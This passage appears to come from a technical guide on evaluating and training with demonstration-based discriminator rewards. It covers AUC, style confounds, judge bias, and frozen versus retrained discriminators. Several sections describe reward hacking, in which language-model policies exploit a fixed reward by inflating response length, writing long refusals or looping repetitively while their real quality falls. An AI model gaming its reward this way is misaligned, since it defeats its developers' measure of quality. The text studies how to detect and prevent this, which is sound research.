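The most useful discriminator has the lowest AUC. The other two differ in AUC by only 0.02, but one raises the share of correct answers by 21 percentage points and the other doesn't raise it.

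Wiliński and colleagues report both kinds of figure for PARED. They trained one discriminator for adults and one for children to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses. Each discriminator then chose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to each of 400 new prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared that choice with another candidate picked at random.

| Audience | Held-out AUC | Win rate over a random candidate | 95% interval |
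|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.833 | 54.1% | 48.8% to 59.3% |
| Children | 0.910 | 62.7% | 57.2% to 67.8% |

The adult discriminator ranked a demonstration above a policy sample five times out of six, but its choices may have been no better than random ones. They won 54.1% of the 342 decided comparisons, and at that rate it would take about 570 for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%.

Wiliński and colleagues found little variety among the candidates and consider this a plausible reason for the small gains. If all 16 responses are about equally good, even a perfect reward can't improve the result much. But the judge preferred the same response in both presentation orders in 658 of the 800 comparisons, so the candidates usually differed in a way it could detect. The change of task probably matters too, since the discriminators had learned to tell GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B, not to rank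 responses from GPT-OSS-20B alone.

A developer can tell which explanation applies by asking people to pick the best of the 16 candidates for a sample of prompts. If a second group hardly prefers those picks to random candidates, there was little to gain from selection. If the second group clearly prefers them, better answers were available and selecting by reward failed to find them.

A high AUC with a win rate near 50% is a bad result. A win rate that falls as N grows is worse, because it means the reward favours poor responses, so it's worth measuring quality at several values of N. These results show whether selection helps, but not which cue the discriminator uses.

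### Train a classifier on surface features alone

The next check is to train a simple classifier on the same texts using only features weakly related to quality, such as length, punctuation, the number of headings and bullet points, and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". If its AUC nearly matches the discriminator's, these features may be enough to explain the discriminator's performance. In the four-answer example, the classifier's AUC would be 0.90 and the discriminator's 0.92.

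A near match doesn't prove that the discriminator ignores quality, since the ideal one in that example also uses correctness. The developer can also calculate how much of the variation in the discriminator's scores the surface features predict. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator to length and five topic features. Its scores on held-out responses had a correlation with length of 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children, so length alone accounts for about 88% and 85% of the variance. PARED also includes ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so its scores may depend less on length.

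Benchmark designers use the same check. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet the user's stated needs and one to avoid them. To see whether style revealed the better answer, Ma, Gao and colleagues trained one classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words and another on five measures, including length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy in any of three subject areas.

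Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers, but the function-word classifier reached 65.0% on questions about arts and entertainment. That is well above chance, and 14 of the 22 reward models they tested scored lower on the same questions. The classifier had an advantage because it trained on answers from the benchmark and the reward models didn't. Still, the comparison shows why a developer should judge the surface classifier against the discriminator rather than a fixed threshold.

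A discriminator that scores low on this check may still be judging source, because it may rely on a cue the developer didn't list, such as an opening phrase the model often uses. It can also score high because it is judging quality, since a rambling answer is both longer and worse.

### Cross source with quality

In the training data, most good answers may come from one writer and most bad ones from the other, so a single comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of source. The developer needs good and bad answers from both. For the rice problem, where six people need 450 grams, the four test answers could be:

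- a typed human reply that ends in 450 grams
- the same reply ending in 500 grams
- the model's formatted reply ending in 450 grams
- the same formatted reply ending in 500 grams.

The quality effect is the average rise in score when a wrong answer becomes correct while the style stays the same. The source effect is the average rise when the style changes from the model's to the human's while correctness stays the same. In the four-answer example, the quality effect is 0.98 and the source effect is 4.39. With randomly chosen answers from each writer instead of typical ones, the source effect would be about 3.5, because each writer occasionally uses the other's style.

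The source effect is harmful only if the policy's own answers differ in the source cue. If the policy never wrote in the human style, every answer would lose the same 4.39 points and the ranking would depend on correctness alone. In the example, the policy uses the human style in a tenth of its answers, which is enough for style to account for 88% of the variance in their scores and correctness for 12%. A developer should therefore check the quality effect among the policy's own answers first, then how much the source cue varies among them.

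A quality effect near zero means the discriminator can't detect the errors or gives them no weight. A negative effect means the discriminator rewards errors, as in the earlier case where the model had become more accurate than the humans and the effect was −0.81.

Bad human answers can be hard to find if the demonstrators are experts. A developer can add errors to good answers, but a discriminator might detect these planted errors and miss the kind that the policy makes. When a program can check the result, as in coding, it's better to use mistakes that people and the policy actually made.

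People should also check that the answers differ only as intended. Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers in each pair to be equally good in general and to differ only in how well they met the user's needs. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On meeting the user's needs, the rejected answers scored about 1.5 and the chosen ones almost 5. But the rejected answers also averaged between 0.3 and 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could have gained some of its accuracy from those differences without using any information about the user.

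### Rewrite the style and keep the content

A test that crosses source with quality uses answers from two writers, who may differ in many ways. Rewriting one answer in several styles gives a more controlled test. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) developed this design for preference-based reward models in *RM-Bench*.

RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each prompt, mostly using answers from GPT-4o. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used known solutions or unit tests to find one of each. For general questions, they got the model to add factual errors, and people checked both versions. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

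A question about Schrödinger's cat shows the problem to be measured. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which said that the thought experiment illustrates superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

Each answer has three versions, so a correct answer can be paired with a wrong one in nine ways. Liu and colleagues call a pair easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives accuracy for three of the reward models they tested and one invented for comparison.

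| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Invented: detects every error, but always puts the plainer style first | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The Skywork model had the best average but scored below chance on hard pairs, with only 28.4% accuracy in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The SOLAR model was more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests it favoured plainer answers.

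A discriminator trained on short, informal human demonstrations could behave like the invented model, getting every hard pair right and every easy pair wrong. Its average would then place it 12th among the nearly 40 models in the original study, and a developer who looked only at hard accuracy would think it had no style bias. A large gap between easy and hard accuracy, in either direction, is a sign of that bias. Normal accuracy near 50% would show that the discriminator can't detect the errors even when style doesn't distract from them.

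To test for a discriminator, the developer should take the policy's own answers and rewrite each one in both the demonstrator's style and the policy's. Short-text and Markdown versions are useful only if the two writers differ in length or formatting. *RM-Bench* is also less suited to this test because 284 of its 1,327 prompts are harmful requests for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the unsafe answer. A discriminator could get those pairs right by recognising which model wrote each answer.

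Ma and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every answer in their benchmark and six reward models rescored them. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the reward models didn't depend on wording. The result is less convincing because the paper's figures for the original answers are inconsistent. For two of the six models, the accuracy on those answers given in the paraphrase test is about six points below the average of the figures in the main results.

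A paraphrase by a third model leaves many source cues in place. Classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* still identified the source model of a paraphrased response more than 90% of the time. If a discriminator's AUC falls sharply after paraphrasing, it was relying on wording, but if the AUC stays high, the discriminator may be using content, structure or some other trace of the source. Paraphrasing can also correct an error, drop the sentence that contained it or introduce a new error, so people need to check a sample.

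### Score the reward on preference benchmarks

Public benchmarks such as *RewardBench*, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, contain prompts with a better and a worse response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. High accuracy may not be independent evidence that a reward model judges quality if the model has learned to detect machine-generated text.

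Liu and colleagues object that benchmark designers often save money by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Ma and colleagues also mention that *RewardBench* uses a smaller model for the worse response. A discriminator trained on GPT-4's demonstrations and a small model's samples has learned almost the same contrast, so it could do well on such pairs without having learned to recognise mistakes.

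A developer should check how the discriminator's training pairs were made before giving weight to its benchmark score. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that methods using only demonstrations always treat the demonstration as the preferred response, which they consider reasonable if the expert data is high quality. But accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind only measures how well the discriminator recognises the demonstrator, even if it is labelled "reward accuracy" in a paper or training log.

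The most favourable results for a reward trained on demonstrations come from best-of-N selection. Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator on samples from the SFT model and the initial model, and it matched or beat their preference-based reward model when public reward models scored the selected responses. The discriminator ranked responses from a single policy, so this is stronger evidence that it follows quality than success on pairs from two different models would be.

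The benchmark score is more informative when it is reported separately for pairs written by two different models and pairs written by the same model. If the discriminator's accuracy is high on different-model pairs and near 50% on same-model pairs, it is probably recognising which model wrote each text. Same-model pairs are also closer to what the discriminator will have to rank in use.

Liu and colleagues found that the log ratio between a DPO-trained model and its starting model was more accurate on *RM-Bench* than a separate classifier trained on the same data. This held for each of four preference datasets, with average accuracies of 57.5% to 62.1% for the ratio and 52.2% to 60.1% for the classifier. A log ratio can therefore work as a reward when the labels record preferences, which suggests that a ratio trained on demonstrations is weak more because of its data than its form.

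Even a well-built benchmark only loosely predicts how well a reward model works in use. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 for *RM-Bench* and 0.21 for *RewardBench*. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their own benchmark and by the quality of the results when used with a small Qwen policy. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

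Ma and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation, and it is higher than for the two other benchmarks they tried. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A developer using the benchmark to rule out weak reward models would have discarded InternLM2-1.8B first because it was the least accurate of the six, yet it had the second-best results in both best-of-16 and reinforcement learning.

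### Check the judge as well

Most of these tests need a judge to decide which answer is better, and the judge is often a language model or another reward model with its own style biases. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A discriminator that always chose the longest of 16 equally good candidates would get a win rate of about 60%, slightly above PARED's pooled 58.2%, without improving quality. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of their measured gain may come from the judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths. They presented each pair in both orders, which removes the effect of position but not of style.

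The bias can also make a good discriminator appear to fail. This may happen if the demonstrators write briefly, the judge prefers long answers, and the reward correctly picks short, accurate responses. Public reward models have the same problem when developers use them as the standard, since many of those tested in *RM-Bench* scored below 50% on hard pairs. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ, and models trained on similar preference data may well share biases.

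Comparing answers of similar length and layout reduces the effect, though it also discards any gain in quality that comes with a change in length. The developer can also have people judge a sample and measure how often the automatic judge agrees. Ma and colleagues did this for all 2,830 pairs in their benchmark, and their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, agreed with people on 97.5%. But they gave the judge each user's list of needs, and one answer in each pair had been written to ignore that list. Sixteen answers from the same policy will usually be much closer in quality, so the developer should check the judge on pairs that are similarly close.

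## What a policy does when the discriminator is fixed

Tests on existing responses show how a discriminator ranks what the policy writes now. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, but a discriminator frozen before training doesn't adapt to the new responses. How far the policy moves depends on the KL penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, suppose first that the discriminator's score is exactly the log density ratio.

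### Training on an exact ratio

For a reward $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reference model also supplied the negative examples, and $r=\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, this becomes

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the reference model cancels out and the best policy is the demonstrator's distribution, $p$. At β = 0.5, the best policy is proportional to $p^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which overshoots the demonstrator. If the demonstrator gives an answer twice as often as the reference model does, the trained policy gives it four times as often as the reference model, before normalisation.

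In the four-answer example, style and correctness are independent, so the formula applies to each separately. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

$$\text{odds}^*=\text{odds}_{\mathrm{ref}}\times\left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\mathrm{human}}}{\text{odds}_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The humans are correct 80% of the time, so their odds of being correct are 4. A model that is correct 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. At β = 0.5, training raises the model's odds to 1.5 × (4/1.5)² = 10.7, or 91% correct. If the model is instead correct 90% of the time, its odds are 9, and the same training lowers them to 9 × (4/9)² = 1.8, or 64% correct.

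| | Human style | Correct, if the model began at 60% | Correct, if the model began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| β = 1 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| β = 0.5 | 99.9% | 91% | 64% |
| β = 0.25 | almost 100% | 99% | 26% |

The weaker model starts out less accurate than the humans, but with a small β it becomes more accurate than they are. It also overshoots them in style. The humans used the model's style in a tenth of their answers, perhaps where a list was useful, and at β = 0.5 the policy almost never uses it.

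At β = 1, the stronger model only loses its advantage over the humans, but at lower values it becomes worse than they are. A developer disappointed by the results at β = 1 might lower β to give the reward more influence, which here would make the policy worse. The reward would still rise, because wrong answers in the human style score highest.

If the classifier has learned only style, the policy's correctness stays at 60% even as its reward rises. At β = 0.5, its average reward rises from −1.76 to 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.20. The program-repair policy that Damani and colleagues trained on a discriminator alone behaved much like this, although they kept retraining the discriminator.

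Accuracy stays the same only because the example makes correctness independent of style. Suppose instead that the model makes more mistakes when it writes briefly, so that 40% of its human-style answers are correct and 62% of the others are. Overall accuracy is still 60% before training. Training on style alone would then lower it to 40%, even though the reward contains no information about correctness.

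In practice, developers often use coefficients much smaller than 0.5. Wiliński and colleagues use 0.01, and Chi and colleagues use 0.001. Both train with GRPO, which usually also rescales the rewards for each prompt, so these numbers don't correspond exactly to β in the formula. Suppose a developer uses $\log D$ as the reward, as PARED does, with β = 0.01. If training reached the optimum, an exact discriminator would take the model that began at 90% correct down to less than 2%.

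### A test with real models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested several values of β without a discriminator, using a ratio they could compute exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, using the log ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the original's as the reward.

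The original model averaged 15.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, and the trained model averaged 46.0%. At β = 1, the fresh copy reached 46.5% and matched the trained model's response length. At larger values of β, its accuracy and response length were between those of the original and trained models. At β = 0.8, it reached 48.0%, higher than the trained model it learned from. Another 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning raised the trained model's accuracy only to 46.9%. Experiments on code gave similar results.

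At β = 0.67, though, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to produce tokens whose log ratios are too large because of bias. Responses also kept getting longer as β fell below 1. These conditions were unusually favourable, because the two models differed only by training that had rewarded correct answers. A human demonstrator differs from a model in many other ways, so overshooting would exaggerate those differences as well.

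### When there is no optimum

*DreOPD* (2026) applies the same kind of overshooting to flow-matching models, which are used mainly to generate images. It states that the formula for the best policy holds only if the probabilities have a finite sum before normalisation.

Response length shows how this can fail. In *LLM or Human?*, the lengths of human abstracts had 6.1 times the variance of the lengths of model-rewritten ones. Suppose both sets of lengths are normally distributed and the reward is the exact log ratio of the human density to the model density. The reward then grows with the square of the distance from typical lengths, because extreme lengths are increasingly likely to be human. The penalty for unusual lengths also grows with the square, but more slowly than the reward if β is small.

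Under these assumptions, an optimum exists only if the variance ratio is less than $1/(1-\beta)$. At β = 0.5 the limit is 2, which the ratio here exceeds, so training would keep making responses longer, in practice up to the developer's maximum. Preventing this would require a β above about 0.84. The average lengths differed by less than 50 tokens, so a developer who compared only the averages would have no reason to expect responses of thousands of tokens.

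### Beyond the discriminator's training data

A real discriminator only estimates the ratio, and it learns from texts that the demonstrator and the original policy wrote. It has no examples of texts that neither would write, so nothing in training corrects its scores for them. Policy training raises the probability of any response with a high score, including one that scores high by mistake. As the policy changes, more of its responses are unlike the texts the discriminator learned from, and such mistakes are likely on those responses.

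If the demonstrations are a little longer than the policy's samples, a discriminator can learn that longer responses are more likely to be demonstrations. This is true for the lengths it has seen, but a simple discriminator may extend the trend to responses several times as long, which no demonstrator would write. The policy can then get more reward by writing longer responses.

Even a ratio computed from two models' own probabilities can become unreliable on text unlike what those models would write. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the log ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning, and used it to train a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. Training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the policy further in the direction the ratio favoured than training on responses of up to 2,000,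 but the policy scored lower on competition mathematics (45.6 compared with 48.8). They suggest that the later parts of long responses were unlike anything the two small models would write, which made the ratio there large but untrustworthy.

A fixed reward doesn't always fail. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze learned rewards in simulated control tasks and ran each task with ten random seeds. Training worked where the frozen reward captured the true one. In one run of another task, the policy exploited the reward's errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. That failure barely changed the ten-run average, and a developer who tries a frozen reward only once may not see it.

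### PARED with a frozen discriminator

Wiliński and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the discriminator in PARED, whose discriminator takes eight features of a response as input. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5.1's demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens, and trained two copies for 1,250 steps. For one copy, they fitted the discriminators for adults and children at the start and then froze them. For the other, they kept refitting the discriminators to the policy's recent responses.

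| | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Average distance from the demonstrations' lengths, adults | 948 tokens | 174 tokens |
| Average distance from the demonstrations' lengths, children | 987 tokens | 133 tokens |
| Final AUC, adults | 0.094 | 0.546 |
| Final AUC, children | 0.057 | 0.533 |
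| Win rate against the original instruct model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Both policies' outputs started out slightly longer on average than the demonstrations, so making them longer could not make them more like the demonstrator's. The frozen discriminators rewarded length anyway. With length in units of 2,048 tokens, the coefficients on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and those on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88. Because both terms are positive, the score keeps rising past the demonstrations' typical length, and each extra token adds more than the last.

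Lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.1 to the child logit through these two terms. The discriminators also contained interactions that, for both audiences, made length count for more in responses with a high harmlessness rating and for less in those with a high helpfulness rating. Leaving out interactions with topic, the same increase in length would add 3.4 to the child logit of a response that Gemma 3 27B rated 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, but 2.0 if it rated both 9. The fixed reward therefore favored length most in harmless but unhelpful responses, such as long refusals.

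By the end, the average AUC had fallen to 0.076. When given a random GPT-5.1 demonstration and a random policy response, the discriminator scored the policy response as more like GPT-5.1 over nine times out of ten.

The SFT policy's win rate was 79.0% before this training, so the frozen reward made the policy considerably worse. In direct comparisons, the policy with retrained discriminators beat the policy with the frozen one 84.2% of the time. If the judge favoured long answers, as language model judges often do, these figures understate how much harm the frozen reward did.

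The failure depended on which model training started from. When Wiliński and colleagues started from the instruct model without SFT, the frozen run stayed close to the demonstrations' lengths. Its policy won 67.0% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 72.1% when the discriminator was retrained, and a direct comparison between the two policies was inconclusive. At the start of training, the discriminators could separate the instruct model from the demonstrations with an AUC of 0.83, but the AUC for the SFT policy was only 0.52. Because the SFT policy already nearly matched the demonstrations on these eight features, it may have had few ways to raise its reward except by going past them.

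Removing length from the features almost eliminated the difference between the two schedules. With frozen discriminators, the win rate was 83.7% from the SFT policy and 83.2% from the instruct model, compared with 84.6% for both with retraining. The remaining features included the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and a policy that pushed those to extremes would probably still improve according to the judge. A frozen discriminator seems safe when the features it rewards remain good in large amounts, but most source cues don't. Each condition was trained only once, so the figures don't show how often a frozen reward would fail with other random seeds.

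### Adversarial distillation with a frozen discriminator

Chi and colleagues saw the same failure with a discriminator that reads the whole response. Their normal method keeps training the discriminator alongside the student. For comparison, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then froze the student and trained the discriminator on its responses for two epochs. Then they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward.

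After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the fixed discriminator, and some responses reached 1,300 tokens, close to the 1,536-token maximum. GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the discriminator kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

The frozen discriminator had plenty of training on the student's initial responses, so it probably had enough data about the student at that stage. It was also much more flexible than PARED's 44-term formula and could in principle have learned that very long responses are unlike the teacher's. But the warmed-up student would seldom have produced such responses, and more training on the same student would not have supplied them.

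Both discriminators ended up rewarding length despite being so different, but a policy may be able to exploit other cues too. Length is the easiest cue to change, since a policy only has to stop later, and the easiest to notice on a chart. A policy that overused a phrase or a sentence structure might harm its text just as much without a developer noticing.

### Warning signs during training

A developer can log the fixed discriminator's AUC on held-out demonstrations and the policy's latest responses. The AUC should start above 0.5 and fall as the policy becomes more like the demonstrator. If it drops below 0.5, the policy's responses tend to outscore the demonstrations, so training has continued past the point where the two score about the same.

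The AUC can fall below 0.5 whether quality has gone up or down. In the four-answer example with an exact ratio and β = 0.5, the AUC ends at 0.40 for the model that improves from 60% to 91% correct, and at 0.38 for the one that falls from 90% to 64%. A developer who sees an AUC below 0.5 should therefore stop and read the responses. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, because changes that push it in opposite directions can cancel out.

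Response length and format are worth plotting against the demonstrations from the first step. Averages can hide a problem, so the developer should also log the share of responses that hit the maximum length, the share with repeated passages, and the number of headings and bullet points. Chi and colleagues chose their final models by GPT-4o's score but considered only checkpoints with an acceptable response length.

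The most important comparison is between the reward and a separate measure of quality. At regular intervals, a judge or people can compare the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the starting model's. If the reward keeps rising while the policy's win rate stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the discriminator. The measure has to be independent of the reward, so Gemma's ratings would have been a poor choice for PARED, whose policy was already training on them. Feng and colleagues found that a larger reward went with better accuracy for some pairs of models and worse for others, so the reward curve alone can't replace this check.

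Developers can't rely on ordinary training curves either. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with one that collapsed. Both runs scored each token the student wrote by its probability under a fixed teacher model. The loss converged as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one. But 99.4% of the collapsed student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. Accuracy on competition mathematics still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so a developer who watched only loss and accuracy would have thought the run was working.

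Cui and colleagues could see the cause before training began. They sorted the initial student's responses into ten groups by the teacher's score. In the successful pairing, responses in the high-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. In the other pairing, they were more often overlong and repetitive, even though the teacher itself rarely wrote such responses. A developer with a frozen discriminator can run the same check on a few thousand of the policy's samples. Reinforcement learning will make responses like those in the top group more common, so the run isn't worth starting if they are worse than average.

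Developers can also use these measurements to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to stop training Llama 2 7B early, with a reward model trained on preferences. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. According to the paper, this is because the penalty restricts the policy throughout training, including the early part, when the reward is still a good guide.

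### What best-of-N and the KL penalty can limit

Best-of-N selection avoids the most extreme failures because it can make a response at most N times as likely as before. If the policy writes a 1,500-token answer once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 returns such answers at most 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With β = 0.01 in the formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

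But selection still depends on the discriminator's ranking, and in the GPT-2 experiment the selected responses got worse as N grew. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include an unusual response with a mistakenly high score.

A stronger KL penalty makes the discriminator's scores more reliable by keeping the policy closer to text the discriminator has seen, but it doesn't change what the discriminator rewards. Training shifts the log odds of a trait by the trait's effect on the score divided by the penalty coefficient β. In the four-answer example, the shift for style is therefore about 4.5 times the shift for correctness at every β. Raising β from 1 to 2 halves both shifts. The weaker model then adopts the human style only half the time, but its answers are correct only 71% of the time instead of 80%.

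The KL penalty may also do little to limit length. Suppose a policy has the same small chance of stopping at every token, and training lowers that chance until the average response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.63 nats, which at β = 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.006. Real policies stop less randomly. If lengths were normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation of 200 tokens, raising the mean by 906 tokens would add about 10 nats of divergence and reduce the reward by 0.10. For a response that starts at $D$ = 0.5, PARED's two length terms for adults would raise $\log D$ by 0.60, which is more than the penalty in either case.

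A penalty for leaving the initial model's distribution may also do little to discourage repetition. Cui and colleagues found that the collapsed student's responses were highly probable under the initial student. Once a text has begun to loop, a language model tends to predict that the loop will continue.

Feng and colleagues found that different pairs of models needed different penalty coefficients. If the penalty was too weak, the policy could drift to text on which the ratio was unreliable, and if it was too strong, the policy couldn't learn from the ratio. A developer can only find the right value by trying several and comparing the results on an independent measure of quality.

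When the developer knows which cue the policy exploits, acting on that cue is more effective. Removing length from PARED's features is one example. Cui and colleagues kept their teacher fixed and excluded from training every response that reached the length limit, which reduced the collapse and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Neither change would stop a policy from exploiting a cue that nobody had thought to measure.

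## Retraining the discriminator as the policy changes

A frozen discriminator fails when the policy starts producing text unlike anything in the discriminator's training data. The usual remedy is to keep training the discriminator on the policy's current output. Training then alternates between the policy and the discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network.

### The alternating loop

Each round of training has four steps:

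1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The discriminator trains briefly on these responses, labelled 0, and on demonstrations for the same prompts, labelled 1.
3. The updated discriminator scores the new responses.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

Retraining the discriminator counters shortcuts because a cue stops earning reward once the policy uses it more often than the demonstrations do. In the four-answer example, switching to the human style raises the logit by 4.39. Suppose training raises the policy's use of that style from 10% to 99%, past the humans' 90%. A frozen discriminator would still add 4.39 for the human style. But the model style is now ten times as common among the demonstrations as among the policy's answers, so a retrained discriminator scores it 2.40 higher than the human style. This pushes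 the policy back toward 90%. Length works the same way, which is why PARED's responses stayed near the demonstrations' length with retraining but more than doubled in length with a frozen discriminator.

Once the policy uses the human style 90% of the time, the discriminator can no longer use style to tell who wrote a sample. Correctness, which is worth 0.98, is the only difference it can still learn. A retrained discriminator could therefore move on to deeper properties, as Bou and colleagues argue it will. But it has to be able to detect those properties, and retraining alone didn't lead to more working programs in Damani and colleagues' program-repair experiment.

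### What the loop optimises

Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at round $k$. If the discriminator is ideal and the reward is its logit, the reward is $\log p-\log\pi_k$, and the policy step treats it as fixed. The step follows the gradient of the average reward:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p-\log\pi_k\big]\Big|_{\pi=\pi_k}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\log\frac{p}{\pi_k}\,\nabla\log\pi\right].$$

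Compare this with the KL divergence from the policy to the demonstrator, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi-\log p]$. Its gradient at $\pi_k$ has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

The second term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, and the first term is the negative of the reward gradient. A small policy step therefore reduces the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy's distribution equals the demonstrator's.

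This divergence is called *reverse KL* because it averages over the policy's responses. SFT minimises the forward version, which averages over the demonstrations and penalises a policy for missing anything the demonstrator writes. Reverse KL penalises the policy for writing things the demonstrator wouldn't. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* shows the difference with a toy teacher whose probabilities over ten outcomes have several peaks, and a student that can only form a single bell curve. SFT spread the student across all the outcomes, while adversarial training concentrated the student on the part of the teacher's distribution it could reach. The paper presents this as an advantage for a small student, though it can reduce variety.

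Real training follows this gradient only approximately. The discriminator is never ideal, GRPO usually rescales the rewards for each prompt, and using $D$ or $\log D$ as the reward changes the gradient. But the formula does show why retraining prevents the overshooting seen with a frozen discriminator. With a KL penalty toward a reference model, the loop settles at

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;p^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

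a compromise between the demonstrator and the reference model. The table applies this to the four-answer example.

| | Before training | Frozen, β = 0.5 | Retrained, β = 0.5 | Retrained, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human style | 10% | 99.9% | 68% | 90% |
| Correct, weaker model | 60% | 91% | 74% | 80% |
| Correct, stronger model | 90% | 64% | 84% | 80% |

Lowering β takes the policy further past the humans if the discriminator is frozen, but only closer to them if it is retrained. With retraining, the weaker model improves to the humans' 80% accuracy and stays there, while the stronger model drops to 80%. This is because a policy that nobody can distinguish from the human demonstrators makes the same mistakes as they do, at the same rate.

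### From text GANs to self-play

Researchers tried retraining discriminators alongside text generators long before they had capable language models. Text was harder than images because choosing a word is a discrete step, which blocks the discriminator's gradient from passing back into the generator. The gradient can pass through an image because its pixels change smoothly with the generator's weights. Many text GANs therefore used reinforcement learning to train the generator, which gave noisy updates.

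*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared several of these systems with models trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's text better but less varied, so the paper tested the models at a range of temperatures. The ordinary models reliably achieved better combinations of quality and diversity. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably. Its samples were slightly more consistent over a whole text than an ordinary model's, but less consistent locally.

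In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that earlier discriminators had given the generator unreliable guidance. They built theirs from a large pretrained language model, had it score texts by comparing them with one another, and trained the generator with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Their system beat ordinary training on quality and diversity. Later methods also used pretrained discriminators.

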